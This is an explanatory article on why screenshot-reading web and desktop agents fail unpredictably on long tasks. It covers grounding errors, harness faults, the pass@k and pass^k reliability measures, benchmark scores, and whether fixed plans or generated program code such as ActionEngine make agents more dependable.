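# Why screenshot-reading web agents fail unpredictably on multi-step tasks, and whether fixed plans and program code make them more reliable

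## What a screenshot-reading agent does and how its reliability is measured

A vision-based GUI agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It reads screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. Users give it tasks in plain language, such as filling in a form, moving appointments or copying totals from one spreadsheet into another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer models that can do this, and on some tests the best of them now complete more tasks than people do.

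Screenshot-reading agents are also inconsistent. Given the same request and the same starting screen, an agent may book the right appointment on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and therefore about what to fix. To understand the disagreement, readers need to know what the agent does at each step and how to measure its reliability without hiding failures.

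### One step of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery date on an order and save the change. The agent has opened the order page and typed the new date, and the Save button is in view.

An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, captures a screenshot. It sends the screenshot, the user's request and a record of the actions so far to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model replies with a proposed action, such as "click at 912, 640", where the numbers are screen coordinates it has to work out from the screenshot. Turning an intended target, such as "the Save button", into the right element or spot on the screen is called grounding. The harness checks the action, moves the pointer, clicks and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. The Decoder's article *New Google model to autonomously control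 browsers and mobile apps* describes the same loop in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model.

An agent that works this way is a step-by-step agent, which calls a model for every action. Its control logic is the set of rules that determine the order of steps, the loops, the branches and when to stop. The model works these out again each time it reads the screen, instead of following a separate program.

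A screenshot-reading agent chooses from a short list of actions. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that spans desktop computers, phones and the web, where agents can point, type, press keyboard shortcuts, scroll, drag, make touch gestures and wait. An attempt ends when the agent chooses "done" or "fail", or when it runs out of steps or time. The test harness translates each action into a command for the device, so a "click" becomes a mouse event on Linux and a tap command on an Android phone.

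One weakness of this arrangement is that the harness records where it clicked but not what was there. If a banner loads between the screenshot and the click and pushes the Save button down the page, the click lands on something else, often without an error message. The model has to judge what happened from the next screenshot, which gives only a partial view of the computer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) models each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine has a true state, the agent sees an observation of it, and each action leads to a new state with some probability. The true state includes, for example, whether the new delivery date has reached the shop's database, which the screenshot may not show. Shen and colleagues mention a document that looks finished on screen while the exported file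 is wrong. For this reason, they grade an attempt by inspecting the stored result and ignore how the screen looked along the way.

### Reading the page as text

A browser keeps a structured record of every element on a page, called the Document Object Model (DOM). A text-reading agent receives this record, usually trimmed, instead of the screenshot or alongside it. For the order page, the record might list element 47 as a button labeled "Save". The agent answers "click 47", and the browser clicks that element wherever it is on the page, so the agent has no coordinates to get wrong. The agent also receives the order number as text, so it doesn't have to recognize the characters in an image. The text can include rows that a person would have to scroll down to see.

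The DOM can also be incomplete. If a page draws a map or chart as an image, the DOM may contain only an empty element for it, and developers sometimes leave buttons unlabelled. Desktop software has a rough equivalent of the DOM called the accessibility tree, which operating systems provide largely for screen readers. Shen and colleagues found that its quality varies by platform and application, with entries sometimes incomplete or missing. They ran their main experiments on screenshots alone because every platform has a screen. *macOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark paper for Apple computers, describes a similar shift in the field from agents that relied on HTML annotations to agents that see only pixels. Screenshots work across more software, but that doesn't establish whether they make an agent more reliable on an ordinary web page, where the DOM is available.

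### Two standard tests

OSWorld gives an agent written instructions and a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux. After each attempt, a script checks whether the agent completed the task. OSWorld has 361 tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

WebArena covers only web tasks, using working copies of sites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service that researchers run on their own servers. It has 812 tasks built from 241 templates, according to the comparison on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page.

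Both depend on clean resets. Agents change files, settings and accounts as they work, so a second attempt on a used machine would be a different task. On Linux, for instance, Shen and colleagues return the virtual machine to a saved snapshot before they load the data for a task. A run is one complete attempt from a fresh starting state, and reliability describes how the agent performs over many runs of the same task.

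### How small errors add up

Take a task of n steps, and let each step succeed with probability p. If the steps succeed independently of one another and no error can be repaired, then

P(task succeeds) = pⁿ

If steps succeed independently and any error fails the task, an agent that gets 98% of steps right would complete about 67% of twenty-step tasks. At 99% per step, it would complete about 82%.

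An agent is less likely to complete a task as the number of steps grows. Shen and colleagues report that the reference tasks in OSWorld take a person 15.0 steps, compared with 67.54 in their own benchmark. At 99% reliability per step, the formula gives a success probability of 0.86 for the shorter tasks and 0.51 for the longer ones. OSWorld 2.0, a much harder successor to OSWorld, needs roughly 318 tool calls (single actions that the model requests) per task on average, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. At the same 99% per step, the probability of success falls to 0.04.

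Real agents do a good deal better than that on long tasks, and the formula's two assumptions explain much of the difference.

An agent that clicks the wrong tab can see the wrong page in the next screenshot and go back. If an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time notices and undoes half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing twenty steps rises from 0.67 to 0.82. But some mistakes don't show on the screen, and others, like sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone even if the agent notices them.

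Errors also cluster. Most steps in an errand are easy, and a few, such as using an awkward date picker or a list that reloads as it scrolls, account for most of the failures. A twenty-step task with nineteen steps that never fail and one that works two times in three succeeds 67% of the time, just like the task with twenty steps that each work 98% of the time. A success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether somebody has to fix one step, such as the date picker, or make every step slightly more reliable.

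The formula also underestimates success when failures cluster in certain tasks. If every step succeeds in half of a set of twenty-step tasks, and each step succeeds 96% of the time in the other half, the average step success rate is 98%. From that average, the formula predicts that 67% of tasks will succeed. The true rate is 72%, because the failures are concentrated in tasks that were likely to fail anyway.

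### Counting repeated runs

Since the formula is only a rough guide, researchers run each task several times and count how often it succeeds. They report two measures: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. A user who can easily check the result and try again may care about pass@k, while someone who has the agent run payroll every month without checking the result cares about pass^k.

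Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded, as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Researchers compute it for each task and then average over the tasks.

If an agent succeeds on 7 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29, because 35 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes. Cubing the success rate of 0.7 gives 0.34, which is too high on average because it lets the same successful run count more than once. The estimator instead draws runs without replacement (7/10, then 6/9, then 5/8). Pass@3 for the same ten runs is 119/120, since only one group of three consists entirely of failures. The same record therefore shows that the agent nearly always succeeds at least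 once in three tries, but succeeds three times in a row less than a third of the time.

With k = 1 the two measures coincide, and both equal the ordinary average success rate. That is the number most benchmark tables print, and it hides how the failures are spread. Here are three imaginary agents, each with an average of 75%, on the assumption that runs of a task are independent:

| How the tasks divide | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
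|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds on 75% of runs | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed on 50% of runs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Three quarters of the tasks always succeed, a quarter never do | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The owner of the agent in the bottom row can learn its limits and work around them, but the agent in the top row might fail at any task. Real agents are somewhere between the two. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Agent S3, a research agent running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

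Averages can also mislead when researchers compare two versions of an agent. A change could make twenty tasks dependable, meaning that every run succeeds, and make twenty others undependable, while pass^k stays the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore compare each task's results under the two versions. They count the tasks that became dependable, subtract those that stopped being so, and use McNemar's test to check whether chance could plausibly explain the difference. For smaller shifts, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two, they use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the success counts.

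### What the newest models score

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1. On the same test, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% (Anthropic's figure, not Google's) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. The detailed result is for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and 79.5% in Anthropic's table. The two companies used different releases of the benchmark, so their scores shouldn't be compared directly.

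Neither laboratory states the number of runs beside its score, so a reader can't tell whether these are single-run figures. Anthropic shows each model at its highest available effort, meaning the most computation it can spend on thinking. OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort". If that means it ran the model once at each setting and kept the best score, luck will have raised the figure slightly.

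The run counts are known for the slightly older Claude Fable 5. Agentpedia's *Claude Fable 5*, a guide based on Anthropic's technical documentation, reports an average of 85.0% over five runs on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes this benchmark, a repaired release of the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table, lists the same model at 86.0% from one run, with a standard deviation that is necessarily 0.0. With about 360 tasks and a success rate near 86%, chance gives a single run's score a standard deviation of at most about 1.8 points, so the two figures are consistent. Five runs would have been enough to publish pass^5. The average alone can't distinguish the agent in the top row of the table above from the one in the bottom row.

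The scores on OSWorld 2.0 and 2.1 are partial scores, meaning the average share of credit an agent earns on each task's checkpoints. To complete a task, an agent must pass every checkpoint. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours each, and Snorkel AI, a data company that hosts a page on the benchmark, counts an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, earned 54.8% in partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 but completed 20.6% of the tasks. An agent could in principle earn 89% of the credit without completing any task, though an agent with a score that high very probably completed many. Both laboratories also used the "offline set", which OpenAI describes as the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

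Shen and colleagues ran nine models on OS-Omni, a stricter test that grades 300 tasks by the final state of the system. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. The leading models beat people on Linux, but the best result was 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iPhone software, both more than 25 points below the human rate. The models have become very good at this work, but they are still far from reliable enough to do long tasks unsupervised on any machine.

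### Three explanations

Researchers who want to close that gap disagree about what causes it. Some think the agent misreads the screen, and that better perception, especially better grounding, will make it reliable. Others think a model shouldn't repeatedly decide the next step. They would move the control logic into program code or into a fixed plan, which is a sequence or branching program of actions chosen before execution begins. A third group would let the agent keep deciding step by step, because pages change while it works, and would focus on verification, which means checking after an action, or before declaring the task finished, that the intended change happened.

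## The view that agents fail because they misread the screen

An agent has to locate its target again before every click, because the previous action may have moved things on the screen. Even a perfect plan fails if the click lands on the wrong button. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Skill*, note that desktop agents have to repeat this step, called grounding, after every change of state. They cite a 2024 evaluation in which minor grounding errors quickly grew into multi-step failures. On this view, agents mostly know what to do, and a model that reliably found its targets would complete most of the tasks that agents now fail.

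The most direct evidence comes from changing only the grounding model. *BiGrounder (2026)* compares several grounding models under the same planner, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the same limit on interaction. The planner described what to click, and the grounding model turned the description into coordinates. The BiGrounder model had the highest success rate on both live benchmarks, so more accurate pointing was enough to complete more tasks. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current planner might recover from more of the missed clicks, which would reduce the benefit of better grounding.

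Improving grounding also seems to take fairly little compute. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations (2025)* pairs a 3-billion-parameter grounding model with OpenAI's o3 as planner. The pair scored 50.6 on OSWorld-Verified, about the same as a grounding model more than twice the size with the same planner.

*SCUBA (2025)*, a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, names both planning and grounding as the main causes of failure among screenshot-reading agents. To reduce grounding errors, it suggests having the model predict click coordinates several times and taking the majority answer. But most of the improvement it measured came from showing agents a demonstration of the task, which mainly helps with planning.

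### How a click misses

A model often receives a smaller image than the screen it describes. Shrinking the image blurs small text, and it also changes what the coordinates mean. If the screen is W pixels wide and the image is w pixels wide, the harness has to convert the model's answer:

x on screen = x in image × W / w

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent whose harness skipped this conversion. The screen measured 1920 × 1080 pixels, but the model provider's interface shrank each screenshot to about 1440 × 810. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the top left corner. To hit an option that the model located at (284, 396), the harness should have clicked at (379, 528). None of 1,312 clicks landed right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. Once Han corrected the conversion, clicks that had missed three test targets by 122 to 189 pixels came within 5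 pixels of them.

Small and crowded targets leave little room for error. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test that uses high-resolution screens, the *BiGrounder* model found 66.6% of targets, compared with 87.5% on MMBench-GUI L2. In a list, a miss by one row selects another valid item, and no error message appears. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another. It aimed one row too high and moved "Admin" instead.

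Look-alike icons cause a different kind of error, in which the model clicks exactly where it aimed but selects the wrong tool. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *MatToolBench* that this was especially common in Avantage, a program for analyzing X-ray spectra that has several toolbars of similar icons.

Sometimes the target isn't in the screenshot because it is further down the page, inside a closed menu, or in a tooltip that may appear only when the pointer rests on a chart. Browsers draw some drop-down lists outside the page, so these lists never appear in the screenshots that Han's agent receives. In one task the model clicked the same drop-down nine times and gave up. *Tactile (2026)* adds that a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled, selected or ready to receive typing. An agent can therefore read the screen correctly and still type when no field is ready to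 receive the text.

Timing also matters, because a page that is still loading may shift before the agent clicks. Shen and colleagues list acting before the page finishes loading as a typical failure of screenshot-only agents. Han replaced a fixed three-second pause after navigation with a pause of one to eight seconds that ends when the page has settled.

A better visual model would help with small targets and look-alike icons. It wouldn't help when the screenshot leaves out a list or when the model's answer is converted incorrectly afterward.

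### How much of the failure is visual

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) classified the failures in a sample of 300 web tasks by hand and attributed 24.8% of them to visual grounding. In the rest, the agent got stuck while navigating (44.4%), gave plausible but wrong answers (21.8%), or failed to follow its prompt (9.0%). The agent ran on GPT-4V and chose from numbered labels drawn on the page, and it sometimes mistook calendar dates for these labels. These percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

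*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, into four categories. The last column gives the share of 316 OSWorld tasks in which each type of failure occurred.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished | It selects the third page when the task concerns the second | 82.6% |
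| Visual state misunderstanding | The agent misreads something visible | It enters a formula under "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned" | 73.1% |
| Hidden operation blindness | The agent can't find an operation that needs a menu or shortcut | It tries to create a folder with a shortcut that toggles the bookmarks bar | 67.1% |
| Grounding error | The agent intends the right target, but the click misses | It clicks slightly off a menu item | 27.5% |

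The shares add up to far more than 100% because one task can have several labels. They're also shares of all tasks, including successful ones. Since the agent succeeded on only 18.3% of tasks, practically every failed task had a cognitive failure and about a third had a grounding error, so misreading the screen was almost never the only thing wrong.

The mix of errors varies by benchmark. On 50 tasks from WebForge, a web benchmark, grounding errors occurred in 70.0% of tasks, while hidden operations caused problems in only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to dense web pages with many small targets and most controls visible. On AgentNetBench, which grades single actions on stored screenshots, visual state misunderstanding was the most common error type, at 45.1%.

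An AI judge assigned all these labels, and the agent was weak. Current models complete most OSWorld tasks, so their remaining failures may look quite different.

In the same study, Choi and colleagues also tried to help the agent read the screen more accurately. They first gave it full screenshots from earlier, similar tasks. Visual misunderstandings fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.6% of tasks, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%, apparently because the extra images distracted the model. They then gave it small crops around the relevant controls and examples of how to recover from mistakes. Visual misunderstandings fell to 32.3% of tasks, while the success rate rose from 18.3% to 27.2%. If misreading had been the main obstacle, cutting it by more than half should have raised the success rate much more.

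Wu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often misclicks cause a run to fail. They inspected runs by Doubao-seed-1-8, a ByteDance model, on materials-science software. The agent made at least one grounding error in about 30% of the runs that used a graphical interface, and it corrected itself in half of those. The model failed 76% of the graphical tasks. If the inspected runs were typical, uncorrected grounding errors caused about 15% of runs to fail, which is roughly a fifth of all failures.

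Missing knowledge was a bigger problem in some of these programs. JADE, which analyzes X-ray diffraction data, opens with a dialog that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its data file there gets stuck. When Wu and colleagues removed instructions explaining details like this from the prompt, Doubao's success rate on JADE tasks fell from 25% to 5%, although its ability to read the screen had not changed.

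Shen and colleagues tested much stronger models, and their list of failure types for screenshot-only agents is broader. Agents click a neighboring button or misread visible text. They also forget copied values, leave edits unsaved, type into the wrong field, ignore permission prompts and transfer the wrong file between devices. Only the misplaced clicks and misread text are clearly visual errors. The four most frequent groups were grounding errors, losing track of state, unsaved changes, and trouble with timing or platform conventions, but the list doesn't give each group's share of failures.

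*StateAct (2026)* argues that reasoning, rather than perception, is now the bottleneck on long tasks. Its agent checks the state of programs before looking at pixels. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of the tasks on a long desktop benchmark, up from 20.6%, at about a ninth of the cost. This is odd evidence for the claim, since an agent that does better when it relies less on pixels may well have had trouble reading them.

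### Testing one component at a time

When an agent fails a long task, it is hard to tell whether it misread the screen or planned badly, and ordinary grounding tests cover only a single click. Guan and colleagues built ComponentBench to test agents on tasks between these two lengths. It has 2,910 short tasks, 30 for each of 97 kinds of web component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and press that table's Apply button. A script then checks that the page has accepted the right change.

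OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications and Anthropic's Claude Code built the pages. A person then performed every task, which confirmed that the tasks were possible and gave a human baseline. The baseline averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task, while agents could take up to 20 steps.

The design is useful because the same model attempts the same tasks through different interfaces. In pixel mode, the model receives a screenshot and returns coordinates. In a second mode, the controls in the screenshot are marked with numbers, and the model returns a number. A third mode adds the text of the accessibility tree to a plain screenshot, and the model again names an element. Browser-Use, a separate open-source framework, supplies information from the DOM along with the screenshot. It also allows up to four actions per model call, or 80 in total, so its scores aren't strictly comparable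 with the others.

| Model | Pixels only | Numbered marks | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

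Every model did worse with pixels alone than with Browser-Use, but the reasons seem to differ. GPT-5 mini lost 34.2 points when switched from the accessibility tree to pixels, and adding numbered marks restored 29.6 of them. With marks, the model doesn't have to produce coordinates and can see which elements are clickable, so its main problem was probably specifying where to click. Qwen3-VL-235B lost 26.5 points and recovered only 3.9 with marks, which suggests that it depended on the tree's text. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels alone than with either the tree or the marks.

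One comparison supports the perception view. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer small model from OpenAI, scored 28.2 points higher than GPT-5 mini in pixel mode but 4 points lower with the accessibility tree. Its advantage was therefore specifically visual, and it removed more than half of the failures on short tasks.

The effect of clutter also supports this view. On pages with medium clutter, average scores fell by 14.3 points in pixel mode and by 0.2 points with the accessibility tree, so the cluttered tasks evidently weren't much harder in other respects. GPT-5.4 scored higher from pixels than with the tree on uncluttered pages (86.1% to 81.6%), but lower on pages with medium clutter (72.6% to 82.3%). Compact spacing lowered scores by 13.6 points in pixel mode and 4.5 points with the tree.

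The gap is also larger on harder tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 9.8 points higher with Browser-Use than with pixels on the full benchmark, and 23.6 points higher on a separate set of 912 hard tasks.

Agents did worst on components that people can operate in one or two movements. Averaged over the six models and all four modes, they succeeded on 24.4% of tasks with resizable table columns, 38.3% with window splitters and 39.9% with range sliders. They also had trouble with rich text editors (40.7%) and pickers for a range of dates and times (48.9%), though people need more steps for those.

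Access to the DOM helps least with dragging. In the family of components that includes sortable lists and Kanban boards (columns of draggable cards), agents averaged 57.4% with pixels and 29.7% with Browser-Use, whose page-level commands can't reproduce a real drag.

Slider failures that look like misreadings of the screen are often failures to control the pointer. One agent had to drag a meter to 42%. It found the right meter immediately, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, and the agent ran out of steps at roughly 28%. Guan and colleagues call this a calibration error, meaning the agent can't work out how far to move the pointer to reach the intended value. In a rule-based analysis of 8,864 failed runs by five models, calibration errors were the largest category, at 20.2%. Lost temporary states, such as a menu that closes before the agent has chosen anything, made up 19.9%, and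 wrong targets only 11.2%.

When a language model classified the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead, it attributed 31.6% of them to wrong targets. The two analyses cover different models and use different categories, so their numbers don't strictly conflict, but the share of failures attributed to misreading the screen depends heavily on who sorts them. Guan and colleagues also had a second AI reviewer try to refute the explanations of 20 failures, and it changed the category of five. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages in any AI-labeled study, including the one by Choi and colleagues.

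Finally, they ran four models twice on a subset of 278 tasks. In pixel mode, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. About 44% of the tasks succeeded in both runs (the pass^2 estimate) and 61% in at least one (the pass@2 estimate). The changes were concentrated in medium and hard tasks, and in drag and slider components. All four models were less consistent with pixels than with Browser-Use. Gemini 3 Flash changed its result on 9.4% of tasks with pixels and 2.5% with Browser-Use. This fits the view that agents fail because they misread the screen, although an agent that nearly always succeeds also has fewer chances to change.

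### How one misclick spoils later steps

A missed click does the most harm when the agent carries on as if it had worked. Choi and colleagues describe an agent that had to play a video stream in the VLC media player. It did every step correctly, including opening the right dialog, until it misclicked the Play button. The dialog closed without playing anything, and the agent assumed the task was complete. A version with examples of recovery reopened the dialog with a keyboard shortcut and finished the task.

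In other cases the agent continues without correcting its mistake. In Guan and colleagues' list task, the agent moved "Admin" by accident and later moved "Editor", the requested item. It never put "Admin" back, so the final list was wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that had to compare two spectra side by side in Avantage. It kept clicking a similar-looking toolbar icon, each click opened another data grid, and by step 40 there were 19. The agent used up its steps without ever selecting both spectra.

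Loops often start when a click misses, the next screenshot looks much like the last one, and the model proposes the same click again. Of the failed runs that Guan and colleagues analyzed, 55.8% ended in a loop of repeated actions. Loops occurred in every category of failure, at rates of roughly 48% to 67%, so they're better understood as a symptom than as a cause. In one run, the agent had to rearrange a Kanban column to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that the column already matched, and spent all 20 steps reporting that it had finished. The repetition alone would suggest bad decision-making, but the agent's first error was misreading the screen.

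### When the surrounding software is at fault

Han sees a problem with counting visual errors, because a model may choose the right action and still fail if the harness handles it badly. Han divides each step into four stages: the harness parses the model's reply, executes the action, reports what happened and shows the model the new screen. A failure at any stage can look like the model's mistake.

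Parsing failed when the model added the internal markers that chat systems use to end a turn, and the harness typed them into search boxes. This affected 15 of 305 attempts, and 12 of the 13 that Han could score failed. Execution failed when the harness misplaced clicks. It also failed in 79 of 356 typing actions because the model ended its text with a line break to press Enter, as the prompt had told it to, but the harness never pressed the key.

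The harness's reports could also be wrong. After a successful click inside an embedded frame, it reported that nothing had changed, and the model abandoned an action that had worked. The agent also could not observe some values at first, because they appeared only when the pointer rested on a chart and it could not hover.

The conversion error matters most for the perception debate. Choi and colleagues define a grounding error as a click that misses although the agent intended the right target, and a faulty conversion produces such clicks. GPT-5.4 mini passed 77.1% of ComponentBench from pixels alone, so finding grounding errors in 70% of WebForge tasks is reason enough to check the harness. Longer tasks also offer more chances to miss, and the labels don't distinguish between the two explanations.

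Han's version with corrected coordinates solved 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8, and the share that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. That version also included other changes, but misplaced clicks had clearly been causing many of the loops.

In the WebRetriever Challenge, a competition on live websites, the agent's score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four submissions, all with Claude Opus 4.6. The first submission already included the coordinate repair, so the rise came from later changes, such as better text entry, clicks that worked inside embedded frames and a higher step limit. About 7 of the first 10 points came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Each score comes from one run on changing websites, but a gain of 26 points on 100 tasks is too large to be luck alone. How much the same repairs would help another model is unknown.

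One of Han's failed experiments also suggests that the harness doesn't explain all of the failures. In ten tasks where the agent was looping, Han added accurate notes telling the model that its last action had changed nothing. The model acknowledged the notes in its written reasoning but repeated the action. All ten tasks still failed, after the same total of 400 steps. Han concluded that the program itself had to enforce limits on the agent's actions.

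## The view that program code should decide the next step

Han's recommended limits would still let the model choose each step. Some researchers want to go much further and have the model write a program for the task, or fill in parts of one, so that ordinary code handles the loops, branches and stopping conditions. They think models are good at working out what a task requires but unreliable when they have to decide the next step dozens of times in a row.

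### Why a loop in code might be more reliable

One WebArena task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from May to December 2022. For each month, an agent has to filter the orders by status, filter them by date, read the total and clear the filters, which makes 32 operations in all. A step-by-step agent chooses each operation separately, and it has to infer from the screen and its record of past actions which month it has reached. A program stores the month in a variable and repeats the four operations in a loop, so it clears the filters every time.

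In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on this task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked through the pages step by step. It did not reset the filters between months, misidentified some controls and failed the task. ActionEngine, a system that writes the whole program first, produced the loop and completed the task.

Code also makes stopping conditions more consistent. A rule such as "stop when there is no Next button" gives the same result whenever the page is in the same state, while a model shown the same page may stop on one run and continue on another. The rule can still be wrong. If a site grays out the Next button on the last page instead of removing it, the loop never ends. But this happens every time, so a developer can find and fix the mistake.

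Fewer model calls also leave fewer chances for error. If each of the 32 operations succeeds 99% of the time, the formula pⁿ gives a 72% chance of completing the task. A model that writes the whole program in one call does better if its program is right more than 72% of the time. Writing a correct program is much harder than choosing one click, so the single call isn't automatically more reliable. But the threshold falls as tasks get longer, to 37% for 100 operations.

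This comparison leaves out recovery from mistakes. A program can recover only where its author wrote a check. The argument is therefore strongest for long, repetitive tasks, such as the monthly order counts, on sites that behave predictably.

Many web tasks may be predictable enough for program code to decide each step. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) went through the WebArena tasks by hand and asked whether someone could write a program for each one in advance. They judged that 81% needed only fixed code. The other 19% also needed a model to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review was negative, but the order of steps could stay fixed. None required a new plan partway through. They assumed that every site offered a complete programming interface, which real sites don't, and they didn't run an agent on the tasks.

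### Loops that carry on without checking

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, looked for faults in the software that connects models to screens. They filtered about 2,000 bug reports from 40 open-source agents and confirmed 99 faults through developers' fixes or their own reruns. They then searched the other agents for the same mistakes, bringing the total to 335 confirmed failures.

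In 55.5% of these failures, the software continued even though the next step was invalid, its target wasn't ready, or the agent was making no progress. The most widespread fault was a missing check for progress, which appeared in 26 of the 40 agents and accounted for about 80 failures. One desktop agent had to choose an option from a drop-down list, but taking a screenshot closed the list, so the agent kept reopening it and taking another screenshot. Another opened Firefox without checking that it had loaded, and a third sent commands to a terminal window that it hadn't opened yet.

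A few lines of code could catch each of these problems. The program could stop after several identical screenshots, or wait until a window exists before typing into it. Such checks matter because the model often gets no other warning. In 119 of the failures, the software did the wrong thing without crashing or stopping with an error.

The study also supports the argument for fewer model calls. Each reply has to pass through a parser, the code that turns the model's text into an action, and 63% of the agents had faults at this point. One Windows agent crashed on the coordinates "x=331 y=79" because its parser required a comma between them. An agent that calls the model once has far fewer chances to fail this way.

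But moving control into code helps only if the code checks the result of each action. Developers had already written all of these faulty loops in code. Shao and colleagues found that the web agent Skyvern has a function that performs an action and immediately reports it as complete, without checking the page again. A generated program that relied on this function would continue from false information, just as a model would.

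One advantage of code is that developers can look for missing checks before running it. Shao and colleagues built a tool that does this and tried it on 20 other agents. It found 86 of 112 known faults, but 64 of its 150 reports were false alarms. It was worse at finding missing progress checks, which often depend on code in several files.

The percentages don't measure how often agents fail for each reason. Bug reports overrepresent problems that users notice, and searching other agents for known mistakes finds more of those mistakes. Shao and colleagues also studied only faults in the connecting software, so their data can't show how often a model's bad decisions caused failures.

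### From a map of the site to a running program

ActionEngine does much of its work before a user gives it a task. A crawler explores a site from its home page. On each page, a model that can read images identifies groups of related controls and proposes operations, such as sorting posts by date. The crawler tries these operations and records where they lead. Zhong and colleagues describe the process as semi-automated, so it still needs some human help.

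The crawler stores its findings in a map called a state-machine graph, written M = (S, O, T). S is the set of states, which are types of page, and O is the set of operations. T gives the next state for each combination of state and operation. Opening a post, for example, takes the agent from the forum state to the post state. An operation that only reads data, such as collecting all the comments, leaves the agent in the same state.

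A large shop may have millions of product pages, so the map records page types instead of individual pages. Two forums with different posts count as one state because they have the same layout. The crawler saves a rule for finding content that changes, such as "read the text of every comment element", instead of the content itself. The map of WebArena's discussion forum has about 20 to 30 states and 100 to 150 transitions.

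When a user requests a task, ActionEngine sends a model the request and the part of the map reachable from the current page. In a single call, the model writes a sketch of a Python program. The sketch contains the loops and conditions, with placeholders for the browser actions. Values that are available only while the program runs, such as a username, appear as variables.

The next stage, called linking, works out how to reach each operation. It uses breadth-first search, which checks every state one operation away, then every state two operations away, and so on until it finds the right page. For operations inside a loop, the path may also have to lead back to the page where the loop began, so that the second pass starts in the right place. If the search finds no path, a model can suggest going back to the home page or using a similar operation.

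ActionEngine then translates the program into commands for Playwright, a library that controls web browsers, and runs it. At this stage code determines every action, though the program can still call a model to interpret text. In one task, the agent has to reply to "the manager of the website" in a forum thread. The program collects the post and its comments, uses a model to identify the manager, and follows one of two branches depending on whether that person wrote the post or a comment. The code worked, but the model picked a user whose name resembled the website's, and the benchmark's answer was someone else. A fixed program can keep an agent from losing track of which step it is on, but it doesn't make this kind of judgment easier.

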